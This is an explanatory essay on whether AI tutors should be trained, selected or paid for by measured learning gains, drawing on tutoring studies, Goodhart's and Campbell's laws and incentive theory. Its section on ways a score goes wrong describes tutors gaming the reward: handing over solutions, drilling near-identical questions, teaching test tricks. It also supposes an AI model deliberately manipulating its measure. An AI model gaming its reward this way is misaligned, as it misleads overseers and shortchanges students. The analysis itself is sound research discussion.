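# Should AI tutors be optimized on measured learning gains?

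## What AI tutors are and how learning gains are measured

An AI tutor is software that uses artificial intelligence to teach one student at a time by explaining, asking questions, commenting on the student's work or picking the next exercise. For decades researchers wrote every hint and feedback rule in such programs by hand. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, made most of that labour unnecessary. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) observes that a single prompt is now enough to produce a fluent conversational tutor. But a fluent tutor doesn't necessarily teach well, because a model that is good at solving problems tends to give the student the full answer, where a good human tutor would often hold it back.

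One proposed remedy is to measure how much students' test scores rise after they use a tutor, and then to train, choose or pay for tutors based on that rise. But a test score is a measurable proxy for what parents and schools care about, such as whether a child can still handle fractions next year and will use them at work. A tutor that raises test scores may or may not improve those outcomes.

The question is pressing because so many students already use AI to learn. In the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, the latest round of an international survey and test of 15-year-olds, 46% of students in OECD countries reported using AI chatbots at least once a week to help them learn. The questionnaire gave ChatGPT as its example, so the figure surely includes a lot of general chatbot use. Fewer people use purpose-built tutors. Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free online lessons, counted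 2.0 million users of its AI tutor Khanmigo in the 2024–25 school year, including teachers and parents. Research has begun to catch up. For its March 2026 review, Stanford's AI Hub for Education found 20 studies of AI in schools that could test cause and effect. By November, it had found 52.

### Chatbots and problem-choosers

The evidence concerns two quite different kinds of AI tutor. The more familiar kind is the chatbot. A student types a question or an attempted solution, the model replies, and they continue until they solve the problem or stop trying. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) train tutors of this kind on mathematics dialogues of at most 22 turns. Their tutor has only the problem and the conversation so far, so it must infer what the student knows from what the student writes.

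The older kind of AI tutor chooses the student's next problem and doesn't have to hold a conversation. Its best-known method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, dates from the 1990s. For each skill, the program keeps a probability that the student has learned it and updates it after every answer. Suppose the probability starts at 50%, a student who has the skill answers correctly 90% of the time, and a student who lacks it guesses correctly 20% of the time. A correct answer then raises the probability to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%, and a wrong answer lowers it to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.40), or about 11%. The program also raises the probability slightly to account for what the student learned from the exercise itself, and moves on to the next skill once the probability is high enough.

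Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, combined the two in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. Marking answers right or wrong was of little use, because beginners rarely write a working program on the first try (a missing bracket is enough to fail), and knowledge tracing would have estimated that no student had mastered any skill. So they had a language model count each student's serious attempts and judge the quality of the student's chats with the tutor. Their algorithm uses these signals to estimate the student's starting level, highest attainable level and learning speed. It then simulates many sequences of problems at four levels of difficulty, picks the one with the best predicted performance, and assigns the first problem in it. It repeats the calculation after each solution the student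 submits.

When an AI tutor only chooses problems, optimizing it on a measure of learning can change only the order and difficulty of the exercises, which in the Taipei system means one of four options at each step. Optimizing a chatbot this way can change every sentence the student reads, including whether the chatbot gives the answer.

### Three places where a measure can steer a tutor

Developers can use measured learning gains to train a tutor. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, and the training procedure scores each attempt with a number called the reward, then adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Macina and colleagues base the reward on the learning gain of a simulated student, a second language model that takes the test in a child's place. The simulated student attempts the test problem 16 times after each dialogue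 to make the score less dependent on chance. Children would not tolerate this much repetition, which is a large part of why simulated students exist.

A company can also use a measure to choose between finished products, by testing two versions of its tutor on different groups of students and keeping the one with the better results. A school district can do the same with two vendors. Khan Academy ran a series of such tests on Khanmigo between October 2025 and April 2026, discarded the changes that did not work, and reported an improvement of six percentage points.

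Finally, districts can use a measure to decide how much to pay vendors. According to *Should Districts Pay Vendors Based on Student Outcomes?* (Klein, 2026), school districts for years paid vendors of tutoring and educational software the same amount whether or not the product worked, and some now make part of the payment depend on results. The Center for Outcomes Based Contracting, which promotes these agreements in the United States, lists five contracts worth $7.2 million in 2022 and 46 worth $28.0 million in 2025. Over the same period, the share of contract value that depended on outcomes grew from 31% to 42%. The 2022 contracts were all for intensive tutoring, and contracts for educational software came later. K-12 Dive mentions an AI-based platform for English tutoring among the services that districts have bought on these terms.

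Of these, training almost certainly puts the most optimization pressure on the measure. It uses the reward to change the model after every batch of dialogues, so it can produce behaviour that no designer would have thought to try, and it keeps whatever scores well, regardless of why.

Choosing the version of a tutor with the highest measured gains is a weaker form of optimization than training a tutor directly on those gains, and it can only pick from versions people have already built. If the versions' measured results follow a bell curve, the best of ten will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a hundred about 2.5, so testing ten times as many versions less than doubles the winner's lead. Part of that lead is also luck. If chance accounts for half the variance in results, the winner can be expected to lose half its lead on a retest.

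Payment is harder to classify. It acts slowly because it is settled at the end of a contract, but vendors can respond in ways that a training procedure cannot, such as changing which students attend or what they practise in the week before the test. It is unclear whether vendors respond much. The research organization WestEd (2026) studied eight early-adopter districts for the Center for Outcomes Based Contracting and found that the contracts strengthened communication, accountability and the use of data. Three of the programmes in the study raised achievement, but as KQED points out, this does not establish that the contracts caused the gains.

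The three uses can also reinforce one another. A vendor whose pay depends on test scores has a strong incentive to use those scores to select product versions, and to train on them if it can. A vendor without such a contract may still have the same target. In Khan Academy's *Built in the Open*, founder Sal Khan says the organization's number one goal is better results on interim and end-of-year tests.

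### From two test scores to a claim about learning

A pre-test is a test that students take before instruction. A post-test is one they take at the end of instruction, often in the same session, and the learning gain is the rise from the first to the second. Raw gains are awkward to compare, because a student who starts at 80% can gain at most 20 points while one who starts at 20% can gain 80. The normalized gain corrects for this by dividing the rise by the room there was to rise:

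$$g = \frac{\text{post} - \text{pre}}{1 - \text{pre}}$$

Here both scores are fractions of full marks. A student who goes from 40% to 70% gains 30 of the 60 missing points, so g = (0.70 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.5. A student who goes from 80% to 90% also gets 0.5, with a raw gain of 10 points. Macina and colleagues use the formula so that progress on a hard problem counts as much as progress on an easy one. They credit it to Richard Hake's 1998 survey of about six thousand physics students.

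Near the top of the scale, a small change in score produces a large change in normalized gain. A student who slips from 90% to 85%, perhaps through one careless mistake, has a gain of −0.5. If the only other student in the class rises from 0% to 50%, a gain of 0.5, the average of the two gains is zero. But applying the formula to the class's average scores (45% before, 67.5% after) gives a gain of about 0.41. Both calculations are legitimate, so anyone who proposes to train or pay based on "normalized gain" has to specify which one they mean.

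Neither version shows what caused the rise. Students in school also have teachers and homework, and they get a few months older. In a case KQED described in 2024, tutored students met 53% of their district's goals for growth and proficiency, so the tutoring company collected $393,220, an average of $872 per student. Nobody knows how many of those goals similar students would have met without the tutoring. Finding out requires a control group of students who are like the tutored ones in every respect except the tutoring. In practice, this means researchers assign students to the two groups at random.

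Comparing students who happen to use AI with students who do not cannot by itself show whether AI affects learning. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports that 15-year-olds who use chatbots weekly to help them learn do about as well in science as non-users from similar homes, while those who use them almost daily do worse. Heavy use may be harmful, or struggling students may seek help more often. The OECD draws no causal conclusion.

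When a study has a control group, researchers usually report an effect size, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely students' scores vary. If tutored students average 63 points, the control group averages 60, and the SD is 15, the effect size is 3/15, or 0.2 SD. Chung and colleagues found an effect of 0.15 SD for their adaptive sequence of problems, enough to move a student from the middle of the control group to about its 56th percentile.

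An effect size depends on how much scores vary in the group tested. The same three points would be 0.3 SD in a more uniform group with a standard deviation of 10, so effect sizes from a selective school and from a whole city are not directly comparable. An effect size also depends on what the control group received. In Taipei, the control students had the same course and chatbot but a fixed sequence of problems, so the 0.15 SD estimates what the adaptive sequence adds and does not measure whether the chatbot helped.

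### Which test, and when

How well a test measures learning depends heavily on whether the student has help while taking it. A student who solves eight out of ten problems with the chatbot open and three out of ten with it closed has an assisted score of 80% and an unassisted score of 30%, and only the unassisted score is evidence of learning. Assisted scores are much easier to collect because tutoring platforms record them automatically. Chung and colleagues instead gave a written exam in person, without AI. Macina and colleagues similarly hide the tutor's side of the conversation from their simulated student before the post-test.

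Measured gains also depend on who writes the test. Suppose a tutor teaches fractions for a month and raises the share of fraction problems that students can solve from 50% to 80%. On a test that the tutor's developers wrote, consisting entirely of fraction problems, scores rise by 30 percentage points. On an independent standardized test, in which three of the forty questions concern fractions, the same learning raises scores by about two points. The developers' test is more sensitive, so it is better at detecting whether the tutor had any effect. It is also more likely to exaggerate that effect, because the developers know what will be on it and may have shaped the lessons to match, even unintentionally. The independent test is poorly suited to judging a month of fractions, but a rise on it is harder to attribute to lessons shaped around the test.

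A delayed test comes days, months or years after instruction ends and measures what the student has retained. A transfer test uses problems that differ from those the tutor taught. The difference can be small, as in the "near transfer" problems used by Macina and colleagues, which change the numbers or story but keep the solution structure. It can also be large, as when a student who learned about ratios in a mathematics lesson has to notice that a chemistry question requires them.

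Tests of the last two kinds are rare. Adak and colleagues examined 88 studies of tutors based on language models and found that 77 assessed the quality of the teaching in some form. Ten measured learning in human students, and one met their strict standard for transfer or delayed retention. They warn against reading these counts as failure rates, because many of the studies introduced a component or a simulator and did not aim to show that anyone learned. That warning is fair, but even among the 34 studies that reported any consequence for the learner or the task, only ten measured learning in human students and only one met the strict standard.

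So the easiest gain to optimize is an immediate one, on problems close to those the tutor taught, and often on the developers' own test. It is a sound target only if four things are true. First, larger gains must reflect better teaching, rather than chance or students who are easier to teach. Second, they must still reflect better teaching once a training procedure or a company's income depends on raising them. Third, the learning must last beyond the day of the test. Fourth, it must predict something about the student's later life that people value for its own sake, such as further study or earnings.

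## The case for optimizing tutors on measured gains

Developers who don't optimize a tutor on learning gains still optimize it on something else. Its language model has usually been through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's replies and training makes the kinds they liked more common. The company then chooses which version to release based on usage figures, student ratings, an expert's checklist or a hunch. People who favour learning gains therefore argue that these other targets are worse, which lets them concede much of what critics say about tests.

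### The other targets

Engagement is the easiest thing to measure, since the platform records it anyway, but it is hard to interpret. *TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025) counts a 50% increase in dialogue turns as an improvement, while *Learning to Prompt* (Chang, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) counts a reduction of about three turns in longer conversations as one. Both may be right, because the first tutor learned from research projects that run for months and the second helps with ordinary school topics. To find out, someone would have to check what the students learned, because the number of turns doesn't show it.

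The experiment by Chang and colleagues shows how hard it can be to measure learning gains on a live platform. In March and April 2026, they tested a small model that picks one of 20 teaching prompts for each conversation with a Dutch high-school student. One prompt, for instance, has the student explain the topic to the tutor, and another has the tutor coach warmly in small steps. A language model then checks the transcript for 14 features, such as signs that the student understood, and their weighted total is the reward. The researchers also tracked how often students went on to do exercises. Across 656 conversations with 359 students, they did so 19.1% of the time when the system used the prompt it expected to work best, 19.6% with the company's existing prompt, and 28.1% when the system sampled among prompts, though that last difference was not statistically significant. Too few students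 did the exercises for the researchers to measure learning properly.

Even moving on to exercises is an unreliable sign of success. The company already prompts the tutor to show a practice button once the student seems ready, so a tutor rewarded when students move on to exercises could show the button sooner.

Better measures of engagement exist. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) describes a live tutor whose developers track whether students work on a problem or just ask for the answer. There is decent evidence that this kind of engagement matters. Chung and colleagues attribute the gains in their Taipei trial to it. *StudentBench* (2026) compares tutors by how much they raise scores on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study, and found a similar pattern across 1,137 sessions. Faster replies went with more engagement, more engagement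 with more correct practice, and more correct practice with larger gains. But researchers know this only because they tested the students, and if engagement matters because it predicts learning gains, it is odd to trust it over the gains themselves.

Students can be more satisfied with teaching that teaches them less. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers et al., 2019) reports an experiment in large introductory college physics courses. Each student attended one class that used active methods, including group work with feedback from the instructor, and one lecture by an experienced and highly rated instructor. The researchers assigned students at random and kept the content and handouts the same, and the instructor did not promote either method. Students learned more in the active class but felt that they had learned less, so a department that chose between the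 two using student surveys would have picked the lecture.

In interviews described in The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, students called the active class disjointed and worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. Students could easily make the same complaints about a chatbot that answers a question with another question. *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (2026) found something similar when it compared two AI tutors for programming students. By the final session, the students whose tutor drew them into reflective dialogue were learning more than the other group but rated their tutor less favourably.

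It is unclear how general the illusion is. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, against 77% in classes with little, though students were not randomly assigned to these groups. In the randomized trial *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, medical students felt they learned more from the active session. The researchers suggest that people with a degree and a year of medical school may be better judges of their own learning. If so, a twelve-year-old's rating of an AI tutor deserves less weight than a medical student's.

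Raters' preferences have a similar defect when the raters see one reply at a time. A hint that helps a student four turns later looks unhelpful on its own. Perczel and colleagues add that the people who produce such training data are instructed to make replies as complete as possible and conversations as short as possible, which is reasonable for answering a tax question but bad for teaching someone to do a tax return.

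One fix is to have an expert, or a model imitating one, judge the whole conversation. *PEARL* (2026) trains a tutor on such a reward, which covers correctness, the teaching process and emotional support. But a tutor can satisfy an expert's idea of good teaching without producing much learning, or produce learning without satisfying it. In *StudentBench*, models that did poorly on leaderboards of teaching ability still produced gains as large as human tutors did. Perhaps preparing for the GRE mostly takes practice, in which case the leaderboards may measure skills that matter more elsewhere. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) used 10,235 code submissions from a programming course and found that tutors differed in whether students acted on their feedback, and did so correctly. Ratings of teaching quality missed these differences.

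*The learner who does not learn* (2026) scored a tutor's decisions against an expert checklist of rules drawn from learning theory, retrained the tutor on its lowest-scoring decisions, and reports that the tutoring got worse. People who favour optimizing on learning gains can cite this result against checklists, but it should worry them a little too, since a test score is also a simplified measure used as a training target.

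The remaining alternative is to train AI tutors to imitate human tutors. Perczel and colleagues fine-tuned a model on data from 100,000 hours of one-to-one tutoring by people with or pursuing advanced degrees. In conversations with a simulated student, the student's share of the talking doubled and the tutor's questions improved. But a model that imitates tutors also picks up their bad habits. In one benchmark used by Macina and colleagues, human tutors gave answers or solved the problem jointly in about 29% of their moves. Adak and colleagues conclude that this kind of training teaches a model the form of tutoring but not how to weigh one educational goal against another. They also cite evidence that training on tutoring dialogues can make a model worse at reasoning and less factually accurate.

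### Why tests

Parents hire a tutor so that their child can learn to do something she couldn't do before, and a test measures whether she can. In *Are students learning as much as they think they are?*, Deslauriers and McCarty compare education to medicine, where patients want a treatment that cures them, not one that merely makes them feel cured.

Tests also depend less on personal judgment. Two graders will nearly always agree on the mark for an algebra answer, but they can reasonably disagree about whether a hint was well timed. Examiners may still choose bad questions, but they can choose them before seeing any of the tutors and use the same questions for every tutor.

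Optimizing on measured gains also leaves the teaching method open. Training a tutor to follow an expert's checklist or imitate human tutoring sessions fixes in advance what counts as good teaching. A tutor optimized on gains can use other methods wherever they work better, which matters if nobody yet knows how a tutor with unlimited patience and no facial expressions should teach.

Few people argue that tutors should be optimized on measured learning gains alone. Macina and colleagues call a learning-gain reward "the right objective for a tutoring model and, on its own, an insufficient one", because in their experiment the reward alone did not stop the tutor from handing over solutions. They still maximized the gain but added two rules, one against making false statements and one against giving away the solution. Critics have to answer this constrained version of the view.

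### Small improvements at scale

Schools find it difficult to learn from experiments on teaching. A teacher who tries a different lesson in each of two classes of 25 can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 SD, even if the classes are otherwise identical, and very few changes to a lesson have so large an effect. Software can do far better. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual significance level, an experiment needs roughly

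$$n = \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

students in each group. For an effect of 0.2 SD that is about 390 students, and for 0.02 SD about 39,000. A platform with a million students could run a dozen experiments of the second kind at once. Ten improvements of 0.02 SD would together be worth 0.2 SD if their effects added up fully, which they probably would not. Each successful change can also reach every student the same week, while a better way of explaining fractions spreads slowly and imperfectly from one teacher to the next.

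A platform can also easily assign students at random. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* reports that its measures of engagement and accuracy respond within one to two weeks of experimentation. An experiment on learning gains, however, has to wait for students to learn, and it needs them to take the test.

### Attempts before chatbots

The idea of a teaching machine that improves itself by experiment is more than sixty years old. In 1960, Ronald Howard, who helped found the mathematics behind reinforcement learning, proposed that computers could choose the order of instruction for each student. His student Richard Smallwood built such a machine and tried it on real learners in 1962.

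The psychologist Richard Atkinson had an early success with this approach that people still cite. In 1972 he used a program to teach German vocabulary. It classified each word as unlearned, temporarily learned or permanently learned, and chose words to maximize the number permanently learned, as measured by a delayed test. Compared with students who got words in random order, students whose words the program chose did 108% better on that test, and students who chose their own words did 53% better.

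By the end of 2018, researchers had run about forty controlled comparisons of this kind. In 21 of them, the learned policy (the program's rule for choosing what comes next) outperformed every alternative on at least one outcome, usually a post-test score or the time needed to master the material. Ten found no difference. The successes were mostly in narrow tasks such as vocabulary, where psychologists already had good models of memory. For material in which one topic builds on another, like most school mathematics, no learned policy had clearly outperformed every alternative. Many of the successful policies had also been compared with weak alternatives, often a random order. Two further programs were optimized for other targets and met them. One reduced the time students spent on each problem and the other got players to finish more levels of an educational game, but neither result shows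 that anyone learned more.

Some later systems put the rise in test scores directly into the reward. One was the course scheduler in *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*, by Bassen and colleagues. The scheduler's reward depended on the difference between post-test and pre-test scores, according to *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning*. Bassen and colleagues found that it compared well with two simpler methods when they considered learning gains, number of assignments and dropout together.

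Ruan, Nie and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task*, went beyond choosing exercises. Their program taught children in grades 3 to 5 about volume, and whenever a child wrote to it, it chose between a hint, a guiding prompt, encouragement and a smiley face. The work predates ChatGPT, and educators and designers wrote the messages by hand. For each child who finished, the reward was

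$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{8} \max(0,\ \text{post}_i - \text{pre}_i) - 0.013\,h + 0.1\,u$$

where i runs over the eight test questions, h is the number of hints and u the number of replies the child marked as helpful. A child who quit cost the program eight points, as much as the whole test was worth. The first term is not quite the learning gain. A child who gets three new questions right and three old ones wrong has gained nothing, but earns the program three points.

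The researchers assigned 269 children to this program and 70 to a plain version without the story or the guide. Scores rose by 0.84 points out of 8 with the program and 0.44 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Children who started with the lowest scores gained about two points with the program in both this study and a small second one, but their advantage over the plain version was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The program was also still changing its behaviour when the first study ended. It had updated itself 28 times, each time on data from about ten children, and results from so few can vary widely depending on which children are included. Platforms with millions of users can use much larger batches, so the lack of data that limited Ruan and colleagues is less of an obstacle now. Their results still fall far short of showing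 that training on real children's gains works.

### The best guide available

Bailey, Watts and Hart (2026), who have spent a decade studying how the effects of educational programmes shrink after the programmes end, offer the most useful support for this view. They grant that, in the very short term, choosing between two otherwise identical programmes by their effects on end-of-programme test scores "may be the best we can do", though they add that the approach is "not ironclad". They accept it because researchers seldom follow students for years, and schools have to choose something in the meantime.

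The concession is about tutors that are "otherwise identical". It covers small product tests well, because two versions of a tutor that differ only in how they word a hint come close to meeting that condition. Two versions of one tutor don't come close if the second spends the final ten minutes on questions resembling the post-test. Two vendors' products don't either, so the concession covers vendor contracts less well. It hardly covers training by reinforcement learning, which can change everything the tutor says.

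### What the view has to assume

These arguments can hold even if tests miss some of what is worth learning, as long as ranking tutors by measured gain comes closer to ranking them by lasting benefit than the alternatives do. But the ranking has to reflect the teaching, and keep reflecting it once developers and vendors start working to raise the scores.

The case for optimizing on measured gains requires different tutors' gains to fade at similar rates, even if they do not last in full. If one tutor produces a gain of 0.30 SD and another 0.20 SD, and both shrink by 60%, the first is still ahead, at 0.12 against 0.08. If the first gain shrinks by 80% and the second by half, the order reverses, to 0.06 against 0.10, and the tutor with the better post-test results turns out to be the worse choice. The same condition applies to effects on adult life. The case also depends on what the test leaves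 out, such as a child's willingness to do more mathematics, improving along with the scores or at least not declining.

Training on simulated students also requires assuming that what works on the simulation works on children. The tutor built by Chang and colleagues favoured the prompt that has students explain the topic themselves after training in simulation, but switched to supportive coaching after feedback from real students.

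## The case against making gains the target

Critics mostly accept that a test score carries information about learning, but they expect it to carry less once it becomes a target. That idea is about fifty years old and has two sources, which people often treat as one.

### Campbell and Goodhart

The psychologist Donald Campbell set out his version in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a paper on why governments learn so little from their own programmes. "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making," he wrote, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor." Campbell counted this as two laws. The first is that the number becomes less accurate, so a gain of 0.2 SD stands for less learning than it used to. The second is that the activity being measured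 gets worse, so students learn less than they would have if nobody had made the number a target.

Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but one of his examples is close to AI tutoring. In Texarkana, contractors who brought teaching machines and individualized lessons into schools were paid according to each pupil's score gains, and they taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test.

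Speaking about control of the money supply at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He regarded this law as a throwaway remark, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*. Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that a regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in place when researchers collected the data. Suppose that, across a hundred tutors that nobody built to raise post-test scores, those with larger post-test gains also have students who do better a year later. The correlation may not hold for the next hundred tutors if their developers are trying to raise those scores.

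*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how optimizing on a proxy can remain useful, become useless or do active harm. The popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is therefore too strong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the damage depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is extremely large. If tutors differ enormously in how well they teach and the test is only a little off, the top scorers will mostly be good tutors. But if some trick raises scores far more than any teaching could, the top scorers will mostly be the tutors using it. Besides citing Goodhart's law, critics therefore have to argue that such tricks exist and that an optimizer would find them.

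### When only part of the job earns a reward

A second argument applies even if no one uses tricks to raise scores. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers according to test scores. Opponents said that teachers would sacrifice curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing to teach the basic skills on the exam. Holmstrom and Milgrom built a model in which the opponents can be right.

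Suppose a worker has two tasks, and her employer can measure only one of them. She finds an hour on either equally tiring and is willing to work a certain number of hours for a flat wage. On that wage she has no reason to prefer either task, so she divides her time as the employer asks. If the employer adds even a small bonus for the measured task, she moves all her time to it, because only that task earns her anything extra. So if the employer can't do without the unmeasured task, the best bonus is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a builder renovating a house, whose punctuality is easy to measure but whose attention to detail isn't. A more accurate measure of punctuality would not help the homeowner, and by the same reasoning a more accurate fractions test would not help a school that also wants something other than fractions.

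In a small example that shows the size of the effect, a tutor has ten hours to split between teaching a student tested and untested skills. Each kind of skill is worth the square root of the hours spent on it, so each extra hour adds less than the one before.

| Hours on tested skills | Hours on untested skills | Value the test picks up | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.45 | 4.45 |
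| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Anyone watching only the test sees a steady rise, 41% from the first row to the last, while the total falls by 29%. But nearly all of the loss comes at the end. Moving one hour raises the measured part by about 10% and lowers the total by half a percent. This suggests that critics should worry much more about reinforcement learning, which can move all ten hours, than about a company choosing between two wordings of a hint.

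An AI tutor doesn't get tired or earn a wage, so the scarce resource is the student's time. A reward that depends only on the post-test gives the tutor no credit for time spent on anything that doesn't raise the score. The incentive model applies more literally to vendors, because they have to decide what their engineers work on.

Defenders of the target can also draw on Holmstrom and Milgrom, who found that an employer should put the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, and offer strong incentives only in the first. A school could do this by optimizing its AI tutor on basic skills and leaving everything else to a teacher on a fixed salary. This seems right to the extent that the two jobs are separate. They aren't if the tutor reduces the teacher's hours, or if a child becomes so used to getting a hint whenever she pauses that she waits for one in class too.

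### Four ways for a score to go wrong

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways a proxy can diverge from its goal. In the mildest, called *regressional*, the highest-scoring of many versions of a tutor owes part of its lead to luck. This happens with any inexact measure, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest of the four to handle, since one can expect that version to score lower next time, though it is still probably better than average.

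The *extremal* kind is harder to predict. Suppose human tutors set between five and fifteen practice questions a session, and students who get more of them learn more. An AI tutor optimized on gains might set sixty nearly identical questions because doing so produces the highest post-test scores yet recorded. No human tutor has taught like that, so nobody knows what such a student can do a year later. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in AI training generally. High reward goes with real quality early on, but strong optimization then pushes the model towards unusual outputs for which reward is no longer a good guide to quality.

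In the *causal* kind, someone raises the score in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Understanding algebra normally leads to both a good mark and good work later on. But a tutor can also teach students to cross out implausible options, which will raise their marks on any multiple-choice test without improving their algebra. Manheim and Garrabrant give a similar example of a teacher who trains general test-taking skills, after which a student's score on one test predicts her score on another less well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example for language models. If longer answers tend to be better only because informative answers are usually longer, rewarding length produces longer answers that are no better.

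*Adversarial* failures require a second party with its own goals. A vendor paid according to gains could hold the pre-test late on a Friday so that scores start low, or enrol only students who have just done unusually badly and would have improved anyway. Campbell had heard rumours of both tactics, though not of the Friday timing. The second party could also be the AI model, if it is capable of deliberately manipulating the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* ruled this out for its own models, which were too weak, but warned that later ones might be able to do it.

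These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Repeating the test on new students exposes a tutor that won by luck, but the sixty-question drill and the multiple-choice tricks would raise scores just as much the second time.

### Aims that no short test samples

The philosopher of education Gert Biesta questions an assumption behind all of this, that a school knows what it wants and only has trouble measuring it. He argues that effectiveness is always relative to a purpose. *Good education in an age of measurement* (Biesta, 2008) distinguishes a test's technical validity (whether it measures what its designers meant it to) from its normative validity (whether it measures what we value). A fractions test can be technically valid and still leave open how much fractions matter compared with everything else a child might have done that afternoon.

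Biesta proposes that education has three purposes. Qualification gives people knowledge and skills. Socialisation brings them into existing communities and traditions. Subjectification, his word for becoming a person in one's own right, makes them more independent of those traditions. Even mathematics involves all three. A child who learns to divide also joins a practice with a history, and she may come to use mathematical reasoning to question common sense, or to think about division as a matter of fair shares. A twenty-minute post-test samples qualification. Biesta adds that a less effective method can be better if it leaves students room to explore their own ways of thinking.

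*The feedback box* (Hugo, 2026) applies a related standard to AI tutors, taken from the philosopher R. S. Peters. On this view, better performance on a metric counts as education only if the student also understands the reasons, changes how she judges things, and comes to think for herself. A good tutor therefore makes itself unnecessary. An unassisted post-test measures some of this, but it doesn't show whether she would attempt a problem nobody had set, distrust a dubious statistic in an advertisement, or admit that she doesn't understand something. Curiosity, independence, judgment and character mostly become visible over months, and often when nobody is testing her.

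Defenders can correctly point out that usage figures and star ratings also leave out character, but Biesta isn't proposing another metric. He wants teachers, parents and the public to keep arguing about what education is for, because otherwise statistics and league tables will determine the answer by default. His argument gives little help to a school that has to choose between two tutors by the end of term.

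### Whether the untested aims rise too

The obvious reply is that learning gains and the other purposes of education go together. A child who learns to do fractions may become more curious about mathematics, more willing to work alone and less inclined to copy. Biesta acknowledges that the three purposes can support one another as well as conflict.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model covers this case too. Leaving aside errors of measurement, and with their terms rearranged, the best reward for each unit of tested work is

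$$\alpha = B_1 + sB_2$$

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of one more unit of tested and untested work, and s is the change in untested work when tested work rises by one unit. Let both values be 1. If tested work crowds out untested work unit for unit, as in the ten-hour example, s is −1 and the best reward is zero. If it crowds out a quarter of a unit, the best reward is 0.75. And if it brings a quarter of a unit along with it, the best reward is 1.25, more than the tested work is worth by itself.

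So the dispute is about the sign and size of s, which researchers can't determine from ordinary school data. Children with high scores may also be more curious because of their homes, whichever tutor they use. A correlation across existing tutors wouldn't settle it either, because by Goodhart's law it might not hold once tutors are optimized on gains. The right evidence would come from a randomized trial of several versions of one tutor, each optimized on gains to a different degree. Months later, researchers would measure outcomes that were never part of the reward, such as whether students choose a hard optional problem over an easy one, how long they work on something unfamiliar before asking for help, and whether they notice when a confident explanation is wrong.

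If the answers hold steady or improve as the gains rise, the reply succeeds, at least for that tutor and those aims. If they get worse, the critics have a valid objection that improving the fractions test cannot fix. Such a trial would need about 1,570 students in each group to reliably detect a decline of 0.1 SD, so finding no decline among two hundred students would be very weak evidence that there was none.

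### Two positions in between

Some people who accept much of this criticism would still measure learning gains but would not optimize on them. Campbell held a similar view. He thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators when teachers were aiming at general competence, but lost that value once the scores became the goal.

*The learner who does not learn* illustrates this position, though with a checklist score in place of learning gains. The checklist rated each of five planned activities separately, on a scale from −1 to 1. Retraining the tutor raised the average from 0.05 to 0.42 on the weakest cases, while educators' ratings of the same cases fell from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5. Because the checklist ignored how the activities fitted together, the highest-scoring plan repeated the same choices in all five, and the retrained tutor did this in every case. The researchers conclude that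 a measure can be valid for assessment but invalid for optimization. Their data give this only limited support, because the checklist hadn't agreed with the educators before the retraining either (possibly because they rated nearly everything highly), and the retrained tutor's generic wording may account for part of the fall.

Measuring gains without optimizing on them is also hard to stick to. A district that measures gains and then cancels the tutor with the smallest ones has optimized on gains, if only a little. Perhaps the most workable version is to keep certain tests out of training, product selection and contracts, and use them only to detect problems.

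The other intermediate position is to optimize on gains, but only on delayed, independently written tests, and only under constraints that forbid known shortcuts, such as Macina and colleagues' rule against giving away the solution. An argument from Holmstrom and Milgrom supports the constraints. They argue that when an employer can't measure an important task, restricting the worker's other activities can substitute for paying for that task.

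Delayed tests slow feedback. A test three months after the tutoring allows at most four rounds of feedback a year if each round waits for the last. Constraints also stop only the shortcuts that somebody has thought of. And a delayed, independent test of fractions still measures only fractions, so it doesn't answer Biesta's objection.

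## What trials of AI tutors have found

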